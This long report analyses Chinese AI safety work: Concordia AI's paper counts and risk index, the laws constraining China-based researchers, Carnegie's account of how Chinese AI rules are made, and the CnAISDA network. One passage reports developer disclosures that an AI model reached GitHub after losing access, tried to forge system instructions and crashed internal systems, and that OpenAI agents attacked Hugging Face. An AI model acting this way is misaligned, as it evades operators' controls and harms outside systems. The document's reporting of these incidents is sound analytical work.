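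SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding is harder to explain away because it does not depend on how anyone counts small models, and it fits what Zhou and colleagues had found in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* similarly found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the safety commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

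### Concordia's own tests

In 2025 Concordia began to supply some of the missing test results itself. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform rates models from 15 leading Chinese and American developers for risks involving cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia runs the models through benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, and scores their capability and safety separately. A model causes the most concern when it is highly capable and has weak safeguards.

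Concordia summarised the first results in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Over the previous year, the highest risk index had risen by 50% for loss of control and 38% for biology. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. The risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba and MiniMax models rose at first in three areas and then declined, while the biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply. Loss-of-control risk also rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI, so the results did not split cleanly by country.

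The index is better evidence about Chinese models than the paper count because it compares them with foreign models on the same tests. Concordia also had little obvious to gain in Beijing from reporting that two American model families were consistently low-risk. But the index depends on which tests Concordia chooses. One of them, MASK, measures whether a model is honest, and Concordia treats dishonesty as an early warning of loss of control. That is a reasonable guess, but a model can lie in a test without being able to escape human control.

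The platform has continued to publish unfavorable findings. According to 2026 headlines in Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter, safeguards against misuse had improved by the first quarter, but loss-of-control safety had stagnated. By August, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

### Facts and "implications" in the newsletter

The newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers developments between surveys. It had more than 700 subscribers by May 2024, including staff at AI companies, governments and think tanks. A typical item gives the background to an event, describes its content and ends with a paragraph headed "Implications", which gives Concordia's judgement. The background and description are usually easy to check because they concern official announcements, published articles or conference speeches.

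An item in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, from spring 2026, shows the difference. In March, the standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, a subject that had previously shared a group with others such as quantum computing. Concordia took this as a sign that AI safety was becoming a higher priority for the committee, which seems fair. The item also lists TC260's priorities for 2026, which include human-like chatbots, data protection and the safety of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user). But none explicitly mentions loss of control or biological weapons, although work on agents could bear on both.

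Concordia was more sceptical about CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. Concordia welcomed the change but observed that CAICT's published results had narrowed during 2025 to hallucinations and the security of coding models. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 would cover only some of the new risks. An earlier issue of *AI Safety in China* reported CAICT's finding that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Foreign readers who saw only the benchmark's list of topics would have missed these gaps in the testing.

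### Do Chinese and American experts agree?

Tse makes broader claims in public than Concordia does in its surveys. He told CNA that the two countries' experts largely agree on AI risks, and the best support for this comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, Chinese and Western participants agreed on five "red lines" for AI systems: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapon development, cyberattacks and deception. The Chinese signatories included the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the chief executive of Zhipu AI.

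These people matter, but they are not a random sample of Chinese experts. Scientists who attend a dialogue on extreme risk are more likely to worry about it than colleagues who stay away. Zhou and colleagues were more careful than Tse and attributed the consensus to a "small but influential group" in contact with foreign scholars. A survey of a broad sample of researchers in both countries, using the same questions, would test Tse's claim much better.

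Some of Tse's other evidence is also weaker than it sounds. In the *Time* article he wrote that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined, but an AI standard need not concern safety. He added that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. This is good evidence that they enforce their rules, but we can infer little from it about their attention to catastrophic risk, because a product can break Chinese rules by producing forbidden political content.

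The summary of Ng and Tse's interview goes further, saying that China's government and AI community are well aware of the risks and that international coordination is "therefore quite possible". Awareness helps, but two governments can both understand a danger and still refuse to slow down because each fears the other. Even if Tse is right about the experts, his argument needs separate evidence about policymakers.

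### Reporting on a field it helps to build

Concordia has taken part in much of what it describes. By 2024 it was deputy chief expert of the safety governance committee in China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. The 2024 edition calls this committee the most active part of the alliance on frontier safety. The slides mention Concordia's role on the committee only near the end, in a list of Concordia's achievements. Concordia's conflict-of-interest statement says in general terms that it advises on AI safety within China, and mentions consulting fees from companies there.

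Concordia works even more closely with Shanghai AI Lab. In July 2025 the laboratory released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework written with Concordia. The framework sets warning thresholds for dangers such as biological weapons, deception and self-replication. Concordia staff also contributed to a technical report on tests of 18 models against the framework. In its newsletter that month, Concordia called the framework China's first comprehensive one for severe risks from general-purpose AI and described the laboratory's projects as concrete progress. Concordia disclosed its part in the work, but it was still reviewing a document it had helped write.

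Concordia has been less consistent about disclosure since then. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the TC260 working group that Concordia welcomed in spring 2026. The newsletter item about the group gives his post at the laboratory but does not mention the laboratory's partnership with Concordia. Newer readers would not know about the partnership, though regular readers probably would.

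Concordia takes part in some of the events it reports on. At WAIC 2025, it hosted its own safety forum and co-hosted a workshop on AI crises with the Carnegie Endowment, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres. Tse also signed the "Shanghai Consensus", a new statement from the International Dialogues, and Concordia's newsletter then cited the dialogue as a sign of growing consensus among leading experts. An earlier issue, *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), explained that it was late partly because Concordia had taken part in the French AI summit, one of the events the issue covered.

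Taking part gives Concordia information that outsiders lack. Its staff heard Premier Li Qiang's opening speech at WAIC 2025, which was never published in full, and could tell readers that Li had covered some topics in more depth than the official summary did. They also noticed an official from China's economic planning agency say that the government had supported the creation of CnAISDA, the Chinese AI safety network. According to Concordia, no official had publicly confirmed this before. An analyst in Washington could have found the remark in the recording of the three-hour session, but would have needed to know to look for it.

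Concordia seems willing to criticise these events despite its involvement in them. It wrote that the action plan released at WAIC had no clear means of implementation, and that Li's speech, as officially summarised, offered few new positions on safety. It also counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at the conference, against 15 the year before, and called the level roughly constant. An organisation determined to show rising interest could have emphasised the increase.

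The harder problem is that Concordia helps create some of the activity it measures. One of its three main areas of work is building up technical AI safety research in China, and it ran what it describes as the country's first fellowship in AI safety and alignment. If former fellows write papers, the monthly count goes up and Concordia can report more Chinese interest in safety. The papers would be real and the report accurate, but some of the interest would have started with Concordia. It could show readers how much by publishing the number of papers in its database with authors it trained or worked with.

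## How do Chinese law and politics limit organisations that report from inside China?

Concordia decides which papers to count, but Chinese officials have more say over whose money a group in Beijing may accept, whom its staff can safely question and what they can publish. The officials' power comes mainly from laws on foreign non-profits, charities, espionage, data and state secrets, and from rules on software flaws.

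### Foreign non-profits and the police

The Overseas NGO Law took effect in January 2017. According to NPC Observer's *Foreign NGO Law*, its main drafter was the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The law counts foundations and think tanks as overseas NGOs, according to the bilingual text on ChinaFile, an online magazine about China. It therefore covers bodies such as Carnegie and Brookings when they work in mainland China. They can do so lawfully in two ways, both still available in April 2026, according to *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

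- A foreign non-profit can open a representative office. It needs the consent of an official Chinese sponsor and must then register with the police. Each year it sends them a plan of its activities and spending, and later an audited report.
- It can instead run a temporary activity, for up to a year at a time, with a Chinese partner such as a state body or public institution. The partner obtains official approval and notifies the police 15 days beforehand. The money has to pass through the partner's bank account.

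Without one of these arrangements, an overseas NGO may not pay anyone in mainland China to carry out activities there, and nobody there may accept the money. The ban on accepting it applies to every organisation and individual, so Concordia could not avoid the ban by registering as a company. The ban might not cover Concordia's work in Singapore, since the law concerns activities in the mainland.

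Police can enter a foreign group's premises, question people, copy documents and look into bank accounts. If a Chinese partner knowingly takes money from an unregistered group, police can detain the partner's staff for up to ten days in serious cases. The clause most relevant to research covers "harmful information" that endangers national security or harms national interests, but the law does not define the term. An overseas NGO that publishes such information can lose its registration, and police can detain those responsible for up to 15 days even if they committed no crime.

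Exchanges between foreign and Chinese academic institutions follow separate state rules, so an Oxford group working with a Tsinghua centre probably faces different paperwork from a Washington think tank. Still, neither may engage in political activities or endanger China's security. Officials also apply the law unevenly. Ye and Heiss (2024), in *Enforcing Boundaries*, ask why authoritarian governments often work with some foreign NGOs while expelling others, which the text of a law alone cannot explain.

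### Who pays for Chinese non-profits

Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The National People's Congress' *Decision on Amending the Charity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) added this provision, which took effect in September 2024, although ChinaTalk presents it as a principle of the original 2016 law. Charities must also report yearly to the civil affairs authorities on their cooperation with foreign organisations and individuals. They may not carry out or fund activities that endanger national security.

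These reporting duties apply to registered charities. ICNL, a non-profit that tracks such laws internationally, notes that some Chinese civil society groups register as businesses instead, so how far the duties bind Concordia, a social enterprise, depends on its legal form. ICNL also says that registered non-profits must seek approval for foreign donations and international cooperation, and that officials watch advocacy groups much more closely than groups that deliver social services. Research on AI risk could count as either kind of work, depending on whether the researchers publish test results or press for a policy.

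Some scholars see benefits in the two laws. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, argued that the Charity Law let domestic groups register without a government sponsor and gave them new ways to raise money. ICNL agrees about the fundraising, but its account, updated in June 2026, still lists the need for a sponsor as a barrier for all social organisations. A 2018 draft would have exempted four kinds of group, but the government appears to have lost interest in it.

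Some groups have replaced most of their foreign funding with domestic money. According to ChinaTalk, Shawn Shieh, a researcher on Chinese civil society, found that many Chinese non-profits went from receiving 80–90% of their funding from abroad to receiving 80–90% of it from Chinese sources. The figures appear to come from interviews that OpenGlobalRights' *Is China the future for hybrid CSO funding models* describes more cautiously. Many of the rights-based groups interviewed had once received 80–90% of their funding from foreign donors, but only "some of these" now got that share in China. The interviews are good evidence that the switch was possible, but they don't show what happened to the average Chinese non-profit, because the researchers had looked for groups that had relied on foreign funding and tried to replace it.

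A change of donors can also change the work. OpenGlobalRights describes a centre that trained civil society activists with foreign money until the government pressed it to close in 2014. Its founder then opened a centre for people with disabilities, supported by Chinese foundations and the local government, and eventually trained blind people as baristas. Friends of Nature, an environmental group, however, kept up its public-interest lawsuits and nearly tripled its revenue between 2015 and 2018. Rights CoLab's *Securing Local Funding for Rights in China* warns that activists doing the most sensitive work may not find new donors so easily.

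Chinese philanthropy is poorly suited to funding AI safety work, even when the work is not politically sensitive. ChinaTalk puts donations to Chinese charities at about $21 billion in 2023, against $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77% of the Chinese total, while individuals gave most of the American total. More than 60% of the Chinese money went to health and education. A new group studying loss of control over AI would find few donors used to funding such work, and the likeliest corporate donors might be the AI developers it wanted to examine. ChinaTalk concludes that safety work in China falls mainly to the state, and doubts that Beijing would allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for addressing AI risk. This last point is a prediction, but it is consistent with how the Overseas NGO Law works.

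### Espionage, data and secrets

The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since 1 July 2023, extends the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data, materials and items related to national security and interests. NCSC (2023), a bulletin from the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that the law leaves these terms undefined, so almost any document could qualify, and that academics and researchers could face legal risk. Global Times (2024), a Chinese state newspaper, called the expansion moderate and argued that the law had clarified what was lawful. Both sources have an interest in the argument, but Global Times quotes the same broad wording, so they disagree only about its effect.

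Two other laws affect what a Chinese source can share. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires officials to grade data by its importance to the state and restricts the export of data they class as "important". The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, now also requires officials to protect "work secrets", meaning internal information that is not a state secret but could do harm if it leaked.

Much of the writing on AI safety in China relies on published standards, papers and speeches, and an analyst who translates a published standard runs little risk under any of these laws. Asking a regulator for an unpublished draft, or an engineer for a company's private test results, is much riskier. The laws therefore most restrict access to the kind of evidence that could show whether companies follow the published rules.

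### Mintz and Capvision

In March 2023 police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained five Chinese employees. That year China's statistics bureau imposed penalties of about $1.5 million on Mintz for 37 "foreign-related statistical investigations" that it had allegedly carried out without approval between 2019 and 2022, according to The Independent's *China frees staff of US consulting firm after two years in prison*. Mintz said it had always acted lawfully. It closed its offices in China and Hong Kong, and the authorities released the five in March 2025. A Reuters report in The Standard, *China releases Mintz employees after two year detention company says*, adds that Mintz had looked into possible forced labour in supply chains linked to Xinjiang. That work might explain the raid, but this is a guess.

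Capvision, a Shanghai consultancy, arranged paid interviews for clients with experts from a pool of more than 300,000. On 8 May 2023 state television announced an investigation of the firm in prime time, with simultaneous raids in Beijing, Shanghai, Suzhou, Shenzhen and elsewhere. The East is Read's *China publicizes State Security investigation into consulting firm Capvision* translates the broadcasts. In one, state security officers described a researcher surnamed Han at a state-owned company, who gave more than a hundred consultations, over 60% of them to overseas clients. They said he had downloaded nearly 5,000 files from his employer's network and passed on three state secrets. He received a six-year prison sentence.

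If the officers' account is accurate, Han did far more than answer questions about public policy. But the officers chose which case to broadcast and gave no independent evidence for their account. According to RTHK (2023), China's foreign ministry said the action would promote the industry's "healthy development" and protect national security. A former Capvision client told KTVZ that the country's whole information environment had "kind of frozen up".

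Neither case involved accusations about AI safety, and both raids came before the revised espionage law took effect, so they do not show how police use its wider definition. Chinese staff and sources were the most exposed in both cases. The authorities detained or imprisoned Chinese employees and a Chinese interviewee, while the foreign clients were out of reach. Engineers in Beijing who talk to a Western analyst may be risking prison, while the analyst may be risking only a visa. Concordia's Beijing staff live under the same laws as the people they interview.

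### Z.ai's ledger of software flaws

Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu, launched a public Security Disclosure Ledger alongside its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. The ledger recorded 2,436 vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could exploit, across 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. In mid-August, the ledger's front page listed 53 vulnerabilities as public and 2,383 as undisclosed. Five of the six recent entries on that page had a number from a Chinese state database as well as an international one.

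Colville reports that Z.ai later took the ledger off its website and now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules in force since 2021 limit how companies can disclose flaws. A company must report flaws in its own products to the industry ministry within two days. People who find a flaw must generally wait for a fix before publishing it, and they may not pass unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker.

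Colville takes the withdrawal as a sign that Chinese laboratories can disclose such information only as long as the government allows it. But he cites no official order, and Z.ai had claimed to list only flaws that were already public. The company may have acted under instruction, out of caution, or because it decided that a count of more than 2,000 undisclosed flaws would attract unwelcome attention. The withdrawal deprived foreign readers of a convenient source of evidence about what a Chinese model could do. They can still look up individual flaws in the state databases, but it will probably be harder to work out how many GLM-5.3 found.

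### Four sensitive subjects

Concordia's work and foreign-based work differ noticeably on four subjects that Chinese officials consider sensitive.

| Subject | Concordia's published work | Foreign-based work |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Leaves out autonomous weapons under a published rule | Kania and Allen studied the PLA's plans and Chinese armed drones |
| Censorship duties | Notes that industry associations focus mainly on content and data security | Colville examined the political questions in official testing standards |
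| Surveillance | Definition of frontier AI probably excludes most of it, such as facial recognition | DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan includes its passage on detecting the public mood |
| Incidents at named companies | Names companies in its risk ratings and criticises missing safety evidence | Colville compared developers' own accounts of misbehaving AI agents |

Concordia states that autonomous weapons are outside its scope, so readers can disagree with that decision and look elsewhere. Its scope rules also exclude AlphaFold, which has no obvious political sensitivity. This suggests the rules are not just a way to avoid awkward subjects, although Concordia may still have found them convenient for that purpose.

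On censorship the difference is one of detail, since readers could not easily tell from the phrase "content security" that the standards include political questions. Concordia could reasonably reply that political censorship has little to do with catastrophic risk. On surveillance, its definition covers general-purpose models, which excludes facial recognition but not a large language model that helps police to monitor dissidents. If a survey of frontier AI left out that use without comment, the definition would not explain the omission.

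Incidents are harder to compare because very little about them has become public. In his survey of technical papers from 2026, Colville found that DeepSeek disclosed the most. It reported that its model reached the code-sharing site GitHub after losing access by other channels, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that early testing of its Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems. MiniMax did not say whether its agents had tried to leave their sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. No developer reported that an agent had broken out of a properly secured sandbox or harmed an outside party's systems.

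Developers might not report such an event publicly if it happened. Chinese measures from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law has no comprehensive public disclosure requirement either. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the public first learned of it from Hugging Face. Colville argues that neither the developer nor the victim would be as reliable a source in China. That is plausible, though he has no example of a hidden Chinese incident.

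An omission alone does not prove self-censorship. In a September 2026 article in a newspaper for Party officials, Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute under Beijing's city government, warned that AI could cause a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. According to Colville's summary, the companies whose difficulties he cited were OpenAI and Anthropic. He may have avoided Chinese companies out of prudence, or chosen the American cases because they were the most serious on public record. His article does show that a Chinese expert can discuss catastrophic risk in an official publication.

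Better evidence of self-censorship would be an author's account of cutting a passage, or a report that covered a type of incident at American companies but left out a well-documented Chinese case of the same type. Pressure on foreign scholars is similarly hard to prove.

Organisations inside China can fairly argue that working there is worth accepting the limits. The political scientist Yu Keping, whom ICNL cites, considers the real space for Chinese civil society much larger than what the law formally grants. Concordia has used some of that space to publish poor risk ratings for Chinese models, and its staff noticed an official's remark about CnAISDA's origins that others had missed. A foreign think tank without an office in China also needs a local partner, because the Overseas NGO Law bars it from holding even a temporary activity there alone.

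Being in China helps an organisation less with published documents than with private conversations and unpublished material, where the laws on espionage and secrets also create the greatest risk. Colville compared the laboratories' published technical papers while working for an Australian think tank, and a Chinese speaker anywhere could have done the same.

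## How does the Carnegie Endowment explain where Chinese AI policy comes from?

Matt Sheehan of Carnegie has tried to work out who decides what goes into China's AI rules. Like Colville, he relies mostly on published Chinese texts, but he has also talked to people who helped draft the rules. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, argued that two groups in the West had overlooked what the rules required. Some commentators dismissed the rules as meaningless because Xi Jinping and the Party can ignore them. Others used them to promote their own plans, as when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, called them a "wake up call to the nation".

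He calls his method reverse engineering. He starts with a finished regulation, splits it into terms and requirements, and looks for where each one first appeared. In his model, ideas pass through four layers before they enter a regulation.

- Real-world roots are the new technologies, business models and scandals that create a problem, together with the economic conditions that limit what the government can do about it.
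- Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine what counts as a problem. In 2018, for example, Xi asked for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable, but left the details to others.
- In the "world of ideas", scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over solutions.
- Party and state bodies compete with one another, then draft and sign the rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the work on the first three major AI regulations.

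Ideas can move back and forth between the layers, and Sheehan thinks the third is often the most important. Ding had already called it a myth that Chinese AI policy came from the top down, but Sheehan described in much more detail where it did come from. He found no sign that Xi had managed the AI rules closely. State media often credit Xi with directing policy in other fields, but they did not do so for the AI rules, which also lacked his usual uncompromising style. This evidence is reasonable but fairly weak, because state media do not report everything Xi does.

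### From a news app to a binding rule

In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) applied the method to China's rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which articles, videos or products a user sees. Sheehan's account begins in December 2016, when Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told a business magazine that his news app Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its readers values. That month the Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, replied that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

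The newspaper's website attacked recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days in September 2017. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. Sheehan acknowledges that the app had faults, including misleading medical advertisements. But he thinks the Party objected mainly because an algorithm now decided which news people saw, rather than an editor it could hold responsible.

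The CAC then needed technical advice. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and the detection of illegal content. The committee wrote a voluntary pledge for companies and a set of technical requirements, which by 2020 had become an official certificate. In December 2019 the CAC also issued a broad regulation on online content that covered recommendation algorithms only crudely. A year later the Party's Central Committee included these algorithms in a long list of legal problems to settle by 2025. Sheehan considers this a success for the CAC, which had spent three years establishing the subject as its responsibility.

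Journalists brought in a different concern. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how the algorithms of two food-delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, set such short delivery times that drivers ran red lights, and some died. The article drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists and went viral. In July 2021 seven government agencies told the platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest". The rules on recommendation algorithms also came to require companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers who worked on the text told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article was the reason. The government was much less sympathetic to drivers who organised, and police often detained the leaders of their strikes.

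### What changed between draft and final text

A draft AI rule normally goes to the other bureaus within the CAC, then to other ministries, then to the public, and finally back to the ministries. More than 100 outside experts may comment on a single regulation, and some write parts of it.

The CAC alone published the draft on recommendation algorithms, on 27 August 2021. The industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator also signed the final version, dated 31 December, which had a new clause against using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the market regulator most likely asked for this clause, since it was running a campaign against the big internet platforms at the time. His explanation fits the dates and the signatures, but he cites no document or interview that confirms it.

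Sheehan is inconsistent about when the clause on workers was added. He lists it among the additions to the final version in one passage, but writes in another that the August draft already included it. The second passage is more specific about dates. If it is correct, the clause shows that public anger influenced the first draft, but not how much the consultation changed that draft.

Companies had more success with a related regulation on deepfakes. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed the more neutral term "deep synthesis", which had never appeared in state media. The CAC used the term in its January 2022 draft. Sheehan could not find out how it had reached the drafters. He suggests that the proposal may have partly backfired, because Tencent had applied the term to many kinds of AI-generated content and the regulation ended up covering them all.

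The generative AI measures of 2023 changed more between draft and final text. The April draft required both training data and a chatbot's answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee. Scholars and companies argued for controls that would not stifle a young industry, and the version published in July was "significantly less restrictive", according to a note added to Sheehan's paper. Singer and colleagues connect the change to the Party's wish to revive economic growth after the COVID-19 lockdowns. Because the leadership already had this reason to loosen the rules, it is hard to tell how far the draft's critics persuaded anyone.

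Enforcement could still be strict after the text was softened. The 2021 rules had created a registry where companies file basic information about their algorithms. In 2023 officials began accepting filings for generative AI only once they were satisfied with the model, which made registration work more like a licence. A draft standard that October specified the tests. It allowed less than 4% of each training dataset to be objectionable and required over 90% of a model's answers to sensitive prompts to be acceptable.

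### From Gao Wen's paper to "human control"

In 2023 Sheehan named three main goals behind China's AI rules: controlling information, managing AI's social and economic effects, and leading in the technology. He treated leadership in regulation as a minor extra and did not list catastrophic risk. About a year later, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reported "mounting evidence" that China shared Western scientists' concerns about extreme risks.

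Sheehan's evidence starts with a 2021 paper co-written by Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory and a dean at Peking University. Gao and his co-authors wrote that if an artificial general intelligence could repeatedly improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities, then without sufficient countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Western researchers had made similar arguments for years, but Sheehan thought the paper important because Gao sat on high-level government advisory bodies and had taught the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, about AI.

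In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In October 2023 Xi used almost the same words in his Global AI Governance Initiative. That month the committee's chair, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Western researchers in a paper that warned of human extinction. China then signed the declaration of the British AI Safety Summit, and in July 2024 Party leaders called for a system to oversee AI safety.

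This sequence shows that a phrase about human control moved from an advisory committee to the president. It is much weaker evidence of Gao's influence, because Sheehan gives no evidence that the committee relied on Gao's paper. Xue is a stronger link, since he chaired the committee and later signed the warning about extinction, but in 2021 he might have been thinking of more ordinary failures. Sheehan's 2023 paper described the same norms as general ethical guidance and didn't connect them to extreme risk.

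Sheehan acknowledged the limits of the evidence. The norms were non-binding and came from a single ministry. When leaders spoke of "controllable" AI, they had long seemed to mean national control over the technology. China also had other reasons to sign the British declaration, including a fear of being excluded from international rule-making. He called the Party's statements in 2024 a mixed picture and judged that leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about AI safety.

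The scientists also disagreed among themselves. At the Shanghai AI conference in July 2024, Gao described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab called for research to shift urgently towards safety.

### A safety institute for talking to foreigners

Sheehan suggested that a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes would be an even stronger sign of official concern. Six months later, in February 2025, CnAISDA appeared at the Paris AI summit. Singer and colleagues concluded that its main job was to represent China in international discussions of AI risk, and they saw few signs that it would test Chinese models.

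CnAISDA is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. During 2024 several groups had competed to become China's safety institute, and some had set up websites claiming the role. Forming a network meant the government did not have to choose among them. The network also includes an institute for industrial development under the industry ministry. Its inclusion surprised Singer and colleagues because it had little background in AI. They suggested it might provide administrative help or represent development interests against the safety specialists.

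The network's best-known figures had warned about AI for years. Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, told the 2024 Shanghai conference that people would "be eliminated" if they did nothing. Xue advises the State Council. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, presented the network to foreigners, both in Paris and in a Hong Kong newspaper. Zeng Yi, who runs Beijing's municipal AI safety institute, has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction.

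Singer and colleagues believe that these experts are sincerely worried, but that the government backed them mainly to take part in global discussions. The network's design supports this view. It launched abroad, had an English-only website and listed a Tsinghua address and telephone number. It appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had over 100 staff and £50 million a year. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

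Two other accounts support this explanation. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), published days before the summit, noted that the international network of safety institutes had initially excluded China, and presented CnAISDA as a bid to be included. Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, by a writer who attended side events there, also described it as an apparent response to the British and American institutes. China's leaders may also be concerned about the risks of AI. The official summary of the Politburo's second study session on AI, held in April 2025, called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems.

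The English version of a document from the Paris launch calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds. The difference matters because a threshold would require someone to decide how much danger is too much. Singer and colleagues printed both versions in an appendix, so anyone who reads Chinese can see the discrepancy. Their later article for AI Frontiers repeated the English wording and said that the document "establishes" these thresholds, although the English version only proposes them.

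### CnAISDA since the launch

Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 Shanghai conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence within China. The results were modest. According to AI Frontiers, companies repeated their December 2024 safety pledge under the network's name, with slightly more emphasis on severe risks, but DeepSeek did not take part this time. The network still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website.

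It was still active a year later. On 18 July 2026 it held a closed-door evening meeting in Shanghai on how to evaluate advanced AI and set standards for it, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated testing, and named long-term loss of control as one of three main risks.

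The institute belongs to Tsinghua and co-hosted the meeting, so this is an organiser's account. It still describes CnAISDA as a platform for dialogue that represents China, and it mentions no government mandate to test models. Members of the network did the testing it describes. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutions should have, which suggests that their role was not settled.

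### Documents, interviews and shared authors

Sheehan's strongest evidence is the history of particular words. A Chinese speaker can search newspaper archives to check whether "deep synthesis" was absent from state media before Tencent's report. Such a search can show when an idea appeared, but not why officials adopted it.

Sheehan relies partly on unnamed advisers who were in a position to know how the *Renwu* article affected the rules. But outside advisers see the part of the process that involves them, and they may exaggerate its importance. Sheehan admits that most of the drafting happened in private. His model may therefore give too much weight to public debate and too little to bargaining between ministries, though his guess about the market regulator shows that he tries to account for such bargaining.

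The CnAISDA study uses a similar mix of sources, including dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Readers can easily check its account of the network's structure against the network's website and launch document. Its conclusion about the government's motives is harder to check, because officials have said little and readers cannot see who told the researchers what.

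The studies are also less independent of one another than their publishers' names suggest. Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest wrote the 2024 IAPS paper before they wrote the Carnegie study with Singer, and all three wrote the article in AI Frontiers. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against superintelligence, cites the Carnegie study in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A reader who found all four could easily overestimate how many people had investigated CnAISDA.

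Carnegie itself appears in Sheehan's history, because a Beijing newspaper cited a Carnegie video in a February 2019 article about deepfakes. Sheehan found that almost every early state media article on deepfakes drew on American research, and he argued that this openness gives Americans a channel of influence. The borrowing is well documented, but Chinese officials can use a foreign idea without wanting the policy its author recommends.

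### Can rules about content predict rules about catastrophe?

China's interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction fit Sheehan's model well. They took effect in mid-July 2026, according to a weekly bulletin from a Chinese industrial-security research centre. Sheehan wrote in 2023 that Chinese regulators tend to deal with one application at a time and replace rules that prove inadequate. The title of the measures suggests both habits, since it names a single kind of service and calls the measures "interim".

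This was an easy test, because chatbots that talk like people are consumer products, much like the services Sheehan had studied. He also expected a comprehensive national AI law, and thought a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024. In February 2024 he wrote that China was debating whether to have such a law at all. In 2026 regulators were still issuing rules for one application at a time.

Catastrophic risk fits the model less well. In Sheehan's cases, policy followed trouble inside China: an unruly news app, a viral face-swapping video, the deaths of delivery drivers. Concern about loss of control reached Chinese officials largely through scientists and foreign summits, without a comparable scandal at home. Singer and colleagues think a major AI incident could quickly turn attention from innovation back to risk. The model supports this view, since the CAC issued rules by November 2019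 after a face-swapping app became a sensation that August. But regulators who learn from each failure are badly prepared if the first serious one might be enormous.

It is also unclear who would write such a rule. The CAC's main expertise is in online content, and Sheehan expected its leading role to become less secure as AI regulation moved to other subjects. Singer and colleagues thought China's economic planning agency might be the department behind CnAISDA. CNA reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, so these bodies may feel little urgency.

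The industry alliance is a harder test of the model. The CAC's draft rule came about two and a half years after the alliance created its committee on algorithms. In September 2023 the alliance set up a committee on AI safety and security under the same director, Shi Lin of CAICT, and Sheehan recommended watching it for signs of future regulation. At the earlier pace, a draft rule might have followed around March 2026. TC260 created its working group on AI safety that month, and CAICT had just added loss of control to its benchmark, but ChinAI's account of the invitation to register shows that companies take CAICT's tests by choice.

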